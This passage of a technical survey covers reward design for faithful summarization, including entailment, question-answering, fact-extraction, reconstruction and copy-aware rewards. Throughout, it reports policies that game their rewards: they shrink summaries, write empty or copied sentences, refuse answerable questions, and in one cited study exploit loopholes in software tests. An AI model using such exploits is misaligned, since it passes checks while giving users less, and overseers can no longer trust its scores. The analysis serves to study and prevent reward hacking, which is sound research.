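The entailment policy did better on both consistency scores, but one of them was its own training reward. Its summaries were also much shorter, and because the classifier gives one verdict for a whole summary, each additional statement is another chance to fail. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers liked the human-feedback summaries mainly for covering more of the post, which neither consistency score measures. The table is reasonable evidence that the entailment reward led to fewer unsupported statements, but it doesn't show which summaries people would prefer.

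The entailment policy also scored higher when the researchers applied the same models to CNN/Daily Mail articles without further training. The classifier accepted 95.0% of the entailment policy's summaries and 91.5% of the human-feedback model's.

### The small model that halved its summaries

Roit and colleagues repeated the training with the heavier penalty on T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. The entailment rate rose substantially for all three. The two larger models' summaries stayed nearly the same length, but the smallest model wrote summaries about half as long as the references, so its higher entailment rate alone would have been misleading.

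One 220-million-parameter model in the main results avoided the collapse. Its summaries averaged 17.7 words, the same as those of the large model with the lighter penalty. The researchers had lowered its sampling temperature because training was unstable. Raters also judged 38.3% of a small model's summaries fully supported, almost the same as the 39.0% for the 11-billion-parameter model with the heavier penalty.

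A medium-sized model can fail in a similar way. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used an entailment reward to train a 770-million-parameter T5 policy on XSum. The summaries quickly became shorter and the share of numbers in them fell, although training had been stable for Roit and colleagues with a model of the same size.

The settings differed in at least two ways. Eisenstein and colleagues used much smaller entailment models than Roit and colleagues, with at most 3 billion parameters. They also measured these changes in a run with a KL weight of 0.03, about an eighth of the 0.25 in Roit and colleagues' heavier setting, though the weights are comparable only if the two rewards were on the same scale. Policy size is therefore only one of several factors that determine whether summaries shrink.

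Eisenstein and colleagues mainly tested whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. They combined the scores of five entailment models, each pretrained from a different random seed. Combining scores helps when one model makes a mistake that the others don't. On XSum it helped only a little, because all five models gave high scores to short, unspecific summaries.

### Are larger models less likely to exploit a reward?

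Roit and colleagues suggest that larger models are essential for preventing this kind of exploit, and offer two possible reasons. A larger policy may be better at satisfying the reward and the penalty together. The starting model used in the penalty is also larger, and it may give a lower probability to uninformative summaries, so the policy is penalized more for writing them. If the second reason is the main one, the benefit comes from a better penalty rather than a more capable policy. Three model sizes on one dataset aren't enough to tell which it is.

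Some later evidence supports them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied training on preferences without a separate reward model and found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a crude reward that favored refusing to answer to train models on questions about images. A much larger judge model classified 42.6% of the answers from a 2-billion-parameter policy as exploits, compared with 18.3% of those from a 32-billion-parameter policy.

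However, the crude reward lowered average answer quality at every model size. With this reward, the judge rated 54.9% of the largest policy's answers worse than those of the supervised model it had started from. A better reward, which also checked for keywords from the correct answer, improved average quality at every size.

In other experiments, more capable policies exploited flawed rewards more. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, diabetes treatment and a video game. True performance dropped for five of them, and larger networks often got a higher reward while doing worse at the real task. In one traffic simulation, the goal was to shorten journeys but the reward was average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a highway, but larger ones learned to stop it on the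 ramp, which let the other traffic move faster but left the car stuck.

Programming experiments suggest a possible reason. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, rewarded models for passing software tests that contained loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any answer. Larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them. A 14-billion-parameter model started reasoning about loopholes roughly 60 training steps before it began exploiting them consistently, and its exploit rate eventually reached about 65%.

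A larger policy can also do better at first and then decline sooner. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the reward came from a language model that reasons before it judges. An 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest quality of the four sizes tested but peaked around step 130. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run. According to the paper, these curves don't show the cause.

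In their experiments with general instructions, described in the first section, Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true quality at almost the same KL distance. The gap between the reward and true quality was also nearly the same for both.

These results may disagree because some exploits are harder to learn than others. Any model can learn to write less, and a small model may have few other ways to raise an entailment reward. Larger models can more often raise it by getting the facts right. Finding a loophole in a test program takes skill, so a more capable model has more opportunities to exploit that kind of reward. This explanation fits most of the evidence, but none of these studies tested it directly.

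Training can also matter more than size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. The review draws no general conclusion about size from comparisons between different models.

### Newer consistency checkers

Recent entailment-based checkers split long texts into smaller pieces. SummaC, for example, compares blocks of the article with blocks of the summary and combines the results. In 2026, Ye and colleagues used SummaC and a metric that compares sentence embeddings to choose one summary from each pair of similar summaries. They then trained the summarizers to make the chosen summary more probable relative to the rejected one.

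The table gives results on XSum. AlignScore is a different entailment-based checker, not used in training. The last column shows how often a ChatGPT model preferred summaries written after this training to those written before it, judging informativeness, coherence and readability as well as factual consistency.

| Summarizer | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | New summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
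| BART (0.4 billion parameters) | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (7 billion) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39.0% |

The older models improved a lot, while the newer ones improved only slightly because they were already much more consistent. For three of the four models, the judge preferred the summaries from before training more often than not. Its explanations cited their greater detail, some of which the trained models had left out, reducing the risk of mistakes. So the loss of detail that Roit and colleagues saw in 2023 also appears with a newer checker and a different training method. No people rated these summaries, and AlignScore may share some weaknesses with SummaC because both rely on entailment.

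In unpublished early tests, Ye and colleagues also used metric scores directly as the reward. The models often lost abilities they had already learned unless both the summarizer and the metric were large. Roit and colleagues had a similar experience with their smallest model.

Checkers now also serve as rewards for answers based on retrieved documents, where designers try to block short answers explicitly. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a reward for biomedical questions:

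reward = correctness × (1 + faithfulness) + format penalty

Correctness ranges from 0 to 1 and faithfulness from −1 to 1. Full support doubles the reward for a correct answer, and full contradiction reduces it to zero. A completely wrong answer gets no reward, however faithful it is to the documents. The format penalty subtracts 0.3 from any answer shorter than 50 characters. Even with a minimum length, a policy can pass a checker by copying, as *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found for long answers.

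Entailment models can also improve faithfulness without training the summarizer. *PrefixNLI* (2025) applies one at each step of generation to detect inconsistencies as soon as they arise. The summarizer's parameters don't change, so it can't learn to exploit the entailment model, but running that model at every step slows generation.

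## What do rewards based on question answering and fact extraction add?

Question-answering rewards can measure how much a summary covers as well as whether it is faithful, while entailment rewards only check whether the source supports the summary. In the main experiments, human raters found summaries from models trained on question-answering scores somewhat more relevant or more faithful, though other parts of the training may explain some of the gain. Fact extraction makes a similar comparison using a fixed list of facts, and it has worked well for chest X-ray reports, where the list is short.

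### How the score works

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, started from the idea that a faithful summary and its source should give similar answers to the same questions. Their score, QAGS, and others like it work roughly as follows:

1. A program picks names and noun phrases from one text and writes a question that each of them answers.
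2. A question-answering model looks for the answers in the other text.
3. A program compares the answers, usually by the F1 of their words.

An example article in *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) reports that the footballers Ross Wallace and Steven Reid could return for a match. The summary names Dean Marney and Steven Reid instead. When asked who could return along with Reid, the question-answering model finds "Ross Wallace" in the article. This doesn't match "Dean Marney", which lowers the summary's score.

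Durmus and colleagues found that their score had a correlation of 0.32 with human judgements of faithfulness on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.26 on XSum, compared with 0.03 and −0.06 for an entailment model. But Maynez and colleagues had found a much higher correlation for entailment on XSum. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *QAFactEval* that different experimental setups often lead to opposite conclusions about which kind of score is better.

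### Which text the questions come from

Suppose an article consists of the sentence "Police arrested two men in Leeds on Monday after a burglary", and the program generates one question about each detail. The table shows how many questions get matching answers in each direction.

| Summary | Questions from the summary | Questions from the article |
|---|---|---|
| Police arrested two men in Leeds on Sunday after a burglary | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
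| Police arrested two men in Leeds after a burglary | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Police arrested two men | 2 of 2 | 2 of 5 |
| Police arrested two men, both plumbers, in Leeds on Monday after a burglary | 5 of 6 | 5 of 5 |

Questions generated from the summary measure precision. Removing the wrong day raises the policy's reward, but removing the place and the burglary as well doesn't lower it. Questions generated from the article measure coverage, so the shortest summary scores poorly. But a summary that leaves out the day scores no higher than one that gets it wrong, and the invented job isn't penalized because none of the questions cover it.

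Questions based on a reference summary also measure coverage, but only of the details its writer chose to include. Questions based on the article give every detail equal weight, so a short summary of a long article will leave most of them unanswered. Gunasekara and colleagues (2021) used questions in both directions, which in principle discourages both inventions and omissions.

The first rewards of this kind measured coverage. *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018) describes a system that turns each sentence of a human summary into a fill-in-the-blank question and rewards the policy for selecting text that helps answer it. Coverage was a sensible target because an extractive summarizer copies from the article and has little chance to invent facts. In a follow-up, *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (2019), people also tried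 to answer questions using the summaries, with promising results compared with other systems.

### Training on questions from the article

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, applied the idea to abstractive summaries. They hid each named entity in turn and had a BERT model look for the missing name in the summary. One score was the F1 between the model's answer and the hidden name. The other was the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the correct answer. Confidence can rise even when the model's best guess stays the same, so it registers smaller improvements than F1 does.

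They first compared these scores with the human ratings from Paulus and colleagues' experiment. With questions from the article, confidence had a correlation of 0.31 with relevance and 0.33 with readability, compared with 0.18 and 0.13 for ROUGE-L. They then fitted a formula to half of the ratings:

reward = 0.86 × ROUGE-L + 2.27 × confidence + 0.64 × answer F1

They trained one summarizer on this reward and another on the same three scores with equal weights. In three further runs, half of the training texts had no reference summary, so the reward for those texts came only from the two question-answering scores. Three English speakers rated the summaries of 50 CNN/Daily Mail articles.

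| Reward | ROUGE-L | Confidence | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 37.44 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.60 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Equal weights | 38.33 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Fitted weights | 37.94 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted weights, plus Reddit posts | 37.88 | 41.54 | 6.60 | 6.26 |
| Fitted weights, plus validation articles | 38.23 | 41.75 | 6.40 | 6.75 |
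| Fitted weights, plus test articles | 37.96 | 42.14 | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| None (human-written references) | – | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

All the models trained with question-answering scores were rated significantly more relevant than the imitation-only model, but none was rated more readable. Adding unlabelled news articles raised relevance further, while adding Reddit posts made little difference. Training on the test articles, without their reference summaries, raised relevance only slightly more than training on validation articles, whose summaries the raters never saw. This suggests that little of the gain came from training on the same articles used for evaluation.

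Scialom and colleagues gave the imitation loss half of the total weight, compared with 0.0016 in Paulus and colleagues' mixed loss. They also tried the smaller weight but got better results with the larger one. These settings don't support their conclusion that their reward could keep summaries readable without the imitation loss, which may have contributed much of the readability.

The two versions without extra texts also show that similar total scores can hide differences in quality. If we apply the fitted formula to their average scores, the version with fitted weights gets 136.40 and the one with equal weights gets 136.43, but raters put them a full point apart on readability. Scialom and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger share of ROUGE in the equally weighted reward.

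Nobody checked these summaries for faithfulness. Since the questions came from the article, a false statement added to a summary would barely lower its reward unless it confused the question-answering model.

### Training on questions from the summary

In *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization via Question Answering*, Nan, Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues (2021) measured precision, meaning whether the article supports what the summary says. The main obstacle was computing time, because QAGS needs separate models to pick answers, write questions and answer them, and one summary can lead to 30 questions. Scoring the 11,490 test summaries of CNN/Daily Mail would have taken 93.6 hours on one graphics processor, or about 29 seconds per summary. Scoring six candidate summaries for every training article would have taken 584 days.

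Their replacement, QUALS, uses a single model that writes a question and its answer together. The model first writes up to 60 such pairs from the summary, and the program discards those whose answers don't occur in it. The same model then estimates how probable each remaining pair would be if it were reading the article instead:

QUALS = average of [log P(pair | article) − log P(pair | summary)]

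Each log-probability is an average per token. In one example, an article describes the crash of an AirAsia flight without giving its number, and the summary calls it flight 4U 9525, a Germanwings flight that appeared in several training examples. The question-answer pair about the airline scores −0.054, so it is nearly as probable given the article as given the summary. The pair about the flight number scores −2.615, so its tokens are on average about 14 times less probable given the article than given the summary.

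QUALS takes about half a second per summary. But when Nan and colleagues used it as a reward with REINFORCE, the summaries became unintelligible after a few hundred updates, and the question-generation model could no longer write meaningful questions about them. The update rule they give has neither a KL penalty nor an imitation term, either of which might have helped.

They switched to contrastive training, which shows the model a good and a bad summary of the same article. The good ones were reference summaries with high QUALS scores. The bad ones were the worst-scoring of six summaries sampled from the model. Training minimizes

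loss = −log p(good summary) − log(1 − p(bad summary))

Only 6,492 of about 204,000 XSum articles had both a good enough reference and a bad enough sample. The best results came from building this set once, so the policy could not learn new exploits over repeated rounds of sampling and scoring.

| Measure | XSum before | XSum after | CNN/Daily Mail before | CNN/Daily Mail after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
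| QAGS | 29.8 | 34.4 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| FactCC | 23.6 | 22.4 | 68.3 | 72.8 |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.2 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 44.4 |

QAGS is closely related to QUALS, so the rise in QAGS scores is weak evidence of improvement. Scores from FactCC, a classifier trained to detect factual errors, also rose on CNN/Daily Mail but not on XSum. FactCC may be unreliable on XSum, because it classified only 21% of the human-written references as consistent.

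The human ratings are more convincing. Annotators compared summaries of 100 articles from each dataset. On XSum, they found the new summary more factually consistent for 18 articles and less consistent for 9, with the rest equal. On CNN/Daily Mail, the counts were 18 and 7. The XSum result alone could be due to chance, but the combined result, 36 to 16, is unlikely to be. Annotators also preferred the new summaries for informativeness, by 22 to 9 on XSum and 42 to 22 on CNN/Daily Mail, so the gain in consistency did not come with a loss of useful content here.

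Training only on the good summaries raised the QAGS score on XSum to 31.9, and this increase was nearly half of the full gain. That part of the gain therefore came from choosing better references to imitate, and the rest came from the bad examples.

### Errors in the questions and answers

Durmus and colleagues checked 100 questions from their system by hand. About 94% were mostly grammatical and asked about the right thing, but the answering model behaved correctly on only 78%. In 14% of cases, it either answered a question that couldn't be answered from the article or found no answer when there was one. Fabbri and colleagues found that the way questions are written and the detection of unanswerable questions are both critical to how well a score based on question answering works.

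In 16% of cases, the answer comparison penalized a correct answer for its wording. For example, "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump" have an F1 of only 0.40. An answer copied word for word gets full credit, so this error consistently rewards the policy for keeping the article's wording.

The question generator can also produce question-answer pairs that misrepresent the summary. In the summary from one of Nan and colleagues' examples, the football manager Lee Clark confirmed an appointment on a two-year contract. The model generated a question about when Clark had confirmed it, with "two-year contract" as the answer. Other errors go undetected because no question covers them, as when an article mentioned 705 leaked emails and passwords and the trained summarizer produced "more than 705".

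False statements in a summary can also end up in questions about its true parts. If we hid Steven Reid's name in the football example, the question would be "Who could return along with Dean Marney?" The article has no correct answer to that, so the summary might lose credit for Reid, whom it got right. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, found that such inherited errors are a major reason these systems can't reliably locate the false words in a summary. A trivial method based on exact word matches did better, and having people help write the questions did not easily fix the problem.

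This matters less for the rewards described so far, which give one score to a whole summary. Question-answering scores had worked well at that level in earlier tests. But it is a strong argument against using them to reward or penalize individual words.

### Comparing findings in X-ray reports

In fact extraction, a program converts each text into a list of facts and compares the lists, without using questions. This is difficult for general news because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Huang and colleagues give the example of "Obama was born in Hawaii" and "Hawaii is the birthplace of Obama". A general-purpose extractor turns these into two facts that don't match. Limiting the program to a fixed list of relations solves this problem, but it then misses any fact whose relation isn't on the list.

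Radiology is a better fit for fact extraction, because much of what matters in a chest X-ray report is whether certain conditions are present. In *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019) trained a model to summarize radiologists' detailed findings. A rule-based program, CheXpert, extracted the status of each condition from the generated summary and from the radiologist's own summary. The reward was the share of conditions on which the two agreed, so leaving out a condition lowered the reward as much as inventing one.

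In one example, the reference summary reports a pneumothorax (air around the lung). A summary that says there is no pneumothorax has a ROUGE-L of 0.77, while a correct paraphrase has only 0.44. Comparing the extracted facts gives the correct paraphrase the higher score.

All versions in the table kept an imitation loss. The researchers evaluated them with factual F1, which is calculated for each condition across all test reports and then averaged, because plain agreement can mislead. If 2% of patients have a condition, a model that always reports it absent is right 98% of the time. The reward, however, used plain agreement.

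| Reward | Stanford ROUGE-L | Stanford factual F1 | Rhode Island ROUGE-L | Rhode Island factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| Facts | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| Both | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

Training on the fact reward raised the fact score most, but training on ROUGE alone achieved most of the same gain, which surprised the researchers. In these short reports, a summary that shares more words with the reference probably also mentions more of the same conditions.

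Two radiologists compared summaries of 50 Stanford reports without knowing who or what had written them. For correctness and completeness, they preferred the model trained on both the ROUGE and fact rewards in 31% of comparisons and the imitation-only model in 14%. They also preferred the model trained on both rewards for overall quality, by 48% to 28%, but preferred the imitation-only model for fluency, by 33% to 7%. The model trained on both rewards was close to the human summaries in overall quality, with the radiologists preferring its summaries in 44% of comparisons and the human ones in 39%. They did not see summaries from the model trained on ROUGE alone, so their judgements don't show what the fact reward added.

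Reward training also made the summaries less generic. The imitation-only model wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its summaries of Stanford's development reports, the reward-trained model in 24%, and radiologists in 17%. A stock sentence like this loses reward whenever the reference lists conditions that it leaves out. But the reward depends only on whether a condition is present, so a wrong adjective, such as "large" instead of "small", would not lower it.

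### Rewarding a summary for what can be recovered from it

A more recent approach replaces separate questions with one larger task, rebuilding missing parts of the original from the summary. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, used this approach to train a 2-billion-parameter model that condenses the histories of AI agents. An agent working on a long search or programming task accumulates more text than it can efficiently reread, and nobody knows in advance which details it will need.

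For each training history, the program removes half of the blocks, which are about 512 tokens long. A second model, which doesn't change during training, tries to rewrite them from the summary and the text that remains. A third model then judges what share of the rewritten content is correct (precision) and what share of the original content it recovered (recall). The reward is

reward = average of (precision + recall) − λ × (summary length / maximum length)

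This reward doesn't require a reference summary. Omissions lower it, as they do when questions are drawn from the article. A false statement can also lower it if it leads the second model to write something wrong.

Without the length penalty, the best strategy would be to copy as much of the history as possible, since extra detail can only help the reconstruction. The researchers got the best results with λ = 0.1, where a summary of the maximum length loses 0.1 from a possible total of 2. This small penalty can still be enough because GRPO compares summaries of the same history, so if two of them allow equally good reconstructions, the shorter one gets a higher reward. With λ = 0.01 the summaries became unnecessarily long, and with 0.2 or 0.5 they lost useful information.

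The evaluation used three tests instead of the reward. Agents used the summaries to search the web (DeepSearchQA) and fix software (SWE-bench Verified), and the third test consisted of questions about past conversations (LongMemEval-S). All scores are out of 1.

| History given to the model | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Summary, no training | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
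| Summary, trained on a judge's overall rating | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Summary, trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Training with the reconstruction reward worked better than training with a judge model's direct rating of the summary, using the same data and length penalty. On the first two tests, agents using these summaries did almost as well as agents with the complete history, at roughly a quarter of the cost. On the third test, they did much worse than agents with the complete history.

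The reward is better suited to an agent's memory than to a news summary. It gives credit for any recoverable detail, whether or not a reader would care about it, so a news summarizer would still need a separate signal of importance. Zhang, Li and colleagues caution that the abilities of the rewriting and judging models may affect what the summarizer learns.

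## How does a faithfulness reward come to pay for copying?

A sentence copied from its source is almost always faithful to it, while a sentence in new words can misstate the source. *Copying Is Not Grounding* gives the example of a passage explaining that California taxes winnings from lotteries elsewhere but not from its own. A language model answering from that passage wrote "California does not tax lottery winnings", which is too broad. Copying the passage would have given a correct answer. A faithfulness reward therefore goes up when a policy copies more, even if the policy is no better at stating facts in its own words.

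In a collection of answers that language models wrote from retrieved passages, human labelers found errors in 1.9% of the copied sentences and 12.2% of the others. Among the tenth of sentences with the least copied text, 13.7% had errors, compared with 0.6% of the tenth with the most.

### Coverage and density

The usual measures of copying come from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, which describes a dataset of 1.3 million news articles with summaries. A program reads the summary from the start and looks for the longest run of words that also occurs in the article. It marks that run as a fragment, moves on to the next word and repeats the search. If the summary has n words and |f| is the length of a fragment, then

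coverage = (1/n) × Σ |f|

density = (1/n) × Σ |f|²

Suppose a 10-word summary contains one copied fragment of three words and another of four. Coverage is 7/10, or 0.7, and density is (3² + 4²)/10, or 2.5. If the same seven words came from seven different places in the article, coverage would still be 0.7, but density would fall to 0.7. A 10-word summary copied in one piece would have a coverage of 1 and a density of 10.

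High coverage alone is weak evidence of copying, because a writer can rearrange single words from the article to say something new. Density shows whether whole phrases were copied. But a long text can reach a higher density than a short one, so density is best compared between texts of similar length.

### Comparing summarizers that copy equally

If copying makes summaries more faithful, a new method can look successful just because it copies more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, tested for this with news headlines from Gigaword and one-sentence summaries of how-to instructions from WikiHow. They sorted each dataset's training examples into four groups by the coverage of the reference summary, and trained a separate BART model, a pretrained text generator, on each group. None of these models was trained specifically for faithfulness, so their results show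 roughly how faithful copying alone can make a summary.

Three crowd workers judged each model's summaries of 200 articles. On Gigaword, the model that copied least had a coverage of 50%, and 71.8% of the judgements of its summaries were "faithful". The model that copied most had a coverage of 87%, and 89.2% of the judgements were "faithful".

The four models form a trade-off curve. Ladhak and colleagues define a system's effective faithfulness as its distance above or below this curve at the same level of coverage. The table shows this comparison for Gigaword, with the "control" values linearly interpolated between neighboring models on the curve.

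| System | Coverage | Judged faithful | Control with equal coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, all training examples | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation drops the training examples that are hardest for the model to predict, and DAE training skips the words of a reference that a checker marks as unsupported. Both methods beat ordinary BART by three or four points, but both also copied more, and neither did better than a control that copied equally. On WikiHow, however, DAE did better than such a control and Loss Truncation did worse.

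Ladhak and colleagues' own method is the selector. Each of the four control models writes a summary, and a classifier trained on the human judgements picks the one with the least copying among those it considers faithful. The selector was above the curve on both datasets, but the evidence for it is modest because, with 200 articles, a difference of two or three points could be due to chance. When the researchers used the human judgements themselves to pick the summary, 98.0% of judgements were "faithful" at a coverage of 63.6%. That figure is inflated because the same judgements both picked and scored the summaries, but it suggests that a faithful summary with little copying was usually available.

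Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied the copying of a finished model instead. While the model wrote, a program multiplied the probability of each candidate summary by

2^(−|f|²/h²)

for every copied fragment f. With h = 4, a four-word fragment halves the probability and an eight-word fragment divides it by 16. The researchers measured new wording on a scale from 0 to 100%, and crowd workers judged one sentence from each of 10,200 summaries.

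A BART model trained on CNN/Daily Mail normally produced 17.6% new wording, and 91.2% of its sentences were faithful. The faithful share fell to 87.0% when 43.5% of the wording was new, and to 76.7% when 70.8% was new. ROUGE-L was nearly the same at the first two settings (41.0 and 41.5), so the difference in copying could not have been detected from ROUGE-L.

Other factors besides copying also influenced faithfulness. At 50% new wording, the trend lines give 84.4% faithful sentences for the CNN/Daily Mail model and 56.7% for an XSum model, whose training references often contain unsupported details. The XSum figure is a slight extrapolation, because that model's summaries never fell below 55.8% new wording. Faithfulness could also differ widely between systems that copied about equally. On CNN/Daily Mail, 91.2% of BART's sentences were faithful, compared with 81.5% for Chen and Bansal's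 system and 67.3% for another system that selects fragments of the source before rewriting. The system that copied most had the highest figure, 92.5%.

Dreyer and colleagues propose an adjusted score, (2 × faithfulness + new wording) / 3, which ranks BART above that system. The double weight on faithfulness is a convention. A policy trained on this score could offset a one-point loss in faithfulness with two points of needless rewording.

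### The reward as a function of copying

*Copying Is Not Grounding* studies faithfulness as a reward. The policy receives a question and several retrieved passages and writes a long answer. The reward R is the share of the answer's sentences that a 7-billion-parameter checker labels as supported by the passages. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages. Otherwise it counts as authored.

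Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied. If the checker accepts a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the authored ones, then

R = [n_c × s_c + (n − n_c) × s_a] / n

Writing ρ for the copied share n_c/n, this becomes

R = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

For example, suppose the model's own sentences score s_a = 0.80 and copied sentences score s_c = 0.95. If 40% of the sentences are copied, the reward is 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.86. If 80% are copied, it rises to 0.92, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before. GRPO magnifies such differences because it divides them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

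The gap between s_c and s_a exists in practice. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B authored and 4.2% of those it copied. The checker rejected authored sentences at a higher rate for all four models and all four question sets in this test.

### What the policies learned

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. In the table, a sentence is "empty" if the checker would accept it given only the question. For example, "The song was released" is empty in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of the known short answers that appear in the model's answer.

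| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words | Copied text | Refusals | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 74 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 14 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 37 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 56 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |

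With plain GRPO, the reward rose almost to its maximum while the answers got much worse. They shrank from 74 words to 14, and 81% of them contained no authored sentence. Writing less raises this reward for the same reason that copying does. It lowers the chance of including an unfaithful sentence, and the reward doesn't measure how informative the answer is.

Llama-3.1-8B learned a different exploit. After plain GRPO, its reward was 99.8, but only 4.6% of its text was copied. It wrote sentences like "A film was made." and "A song was released.", which the checker accepts but which don't answer the question. Exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5. A monitor that checked only for copying would have missed this.

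The KL penalty, with a weight β of 0.04, kept copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and emptier and refusals more than doubled. The researchers argue that no other weight would solve the problem. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward. With β = 0.04, the factor for an answer with a reward of 0.92 is 4.5 times the factor for one with 0.86. With β = 0.4, it is only 1.16 times as large, but the policy still favors the same answer. A heavier penalty therefore weakens both the exploits and the genuine improvements. The researchers did not test heavier penalties.

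The copy penalty subtracts λ times the share of copied text from the reward. The researchers set λ to the gap between s_c and s_a to remove the advantage of copying. In the example above, λ would be 0.15, and an answer made only of copied sentences would get 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, the same as one made only of authored sentences. But an empty sentence that the checker accepts gets the full 1.0, so the policy shifted to empty sentences and refusals. Its reward averaged 92.0 even though it declined 64.5% of the questions, so the checker must have accepted most of the refusals. Across all the models and question sets, a separate judge model found that 47.2% of this method's refusals were on questions that the passages answered at least in part.

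Direct preference optimization (DPO) also increased copying. It trains on pairs of answers, here ranked by reward, instead of scoring new answers during training. Copying still rose from 38.8% to 44.9% when the researchers used only pairs whose two answers contained nearly the same share of copied text. The checker accepts sentences the model wrote itself more readily when they are worded like the passages, so preferring supported answers may have moved the model towards the source's wording.

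### Giving credit to individual sentences

The remedy in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, called Authored-Sentence Credit, changes GRPO in two ways. A sentence now earns credit only if it passes three tests:

1. It is authored rather than copied.
2. The checker does not accept it from the question alone.
3. The checker accepts it from the passages, with a probability p above 0.5.

The credit is 1 − ln p / ln 0.5, which is 0 at p = 0.5, about 0.58 at 0.75, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at 1. The policy therefore gets more reward for sentences to which the checker assigns a high probability than for ones that barely pass.

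The other change is to compare sentences instead of whole answers. Ordinary GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more probable and a good sentence in a low-scoring answer becomes less probable. Suppose answer A has a copied sentence, an empty one and a supported authored one, while answer B has a supported authored sentence and an unsupported one. The rewards are 1.0 and 0.5. If p is 0.9 for both supported authored sentences, the advantages are as follows:

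| Sentence | Credit | Ordinary GRPO | Sentence credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, copied | 0 | +1 | −0.82 |
| A, empty | 0 | +1 | −0.82 |
| A, authored and supported | 0.85 | +1 | +1.22 |
| B, authored and supported | 0.85 | −1 | +1.22 |
| B, unsupported | 0 | −1 | −0.82 |

In real samples, ordinary GRPO distinguishes little between these sentences. Among the sentences whose probability it would have changed, it would have made 72.0% of the copied ones more likely, along with 75.5% of the authored, informative and supported ones and 58.8% of the empty ones.

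The researchers trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on five question sets, three of which were not used in training. A language model from a different family than the checker judged the authored sentences. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's averages across the five sets. "Sentence reward" also compares individual sentences but gives credit for any supported sentence, copied or not.

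| Training | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied text | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
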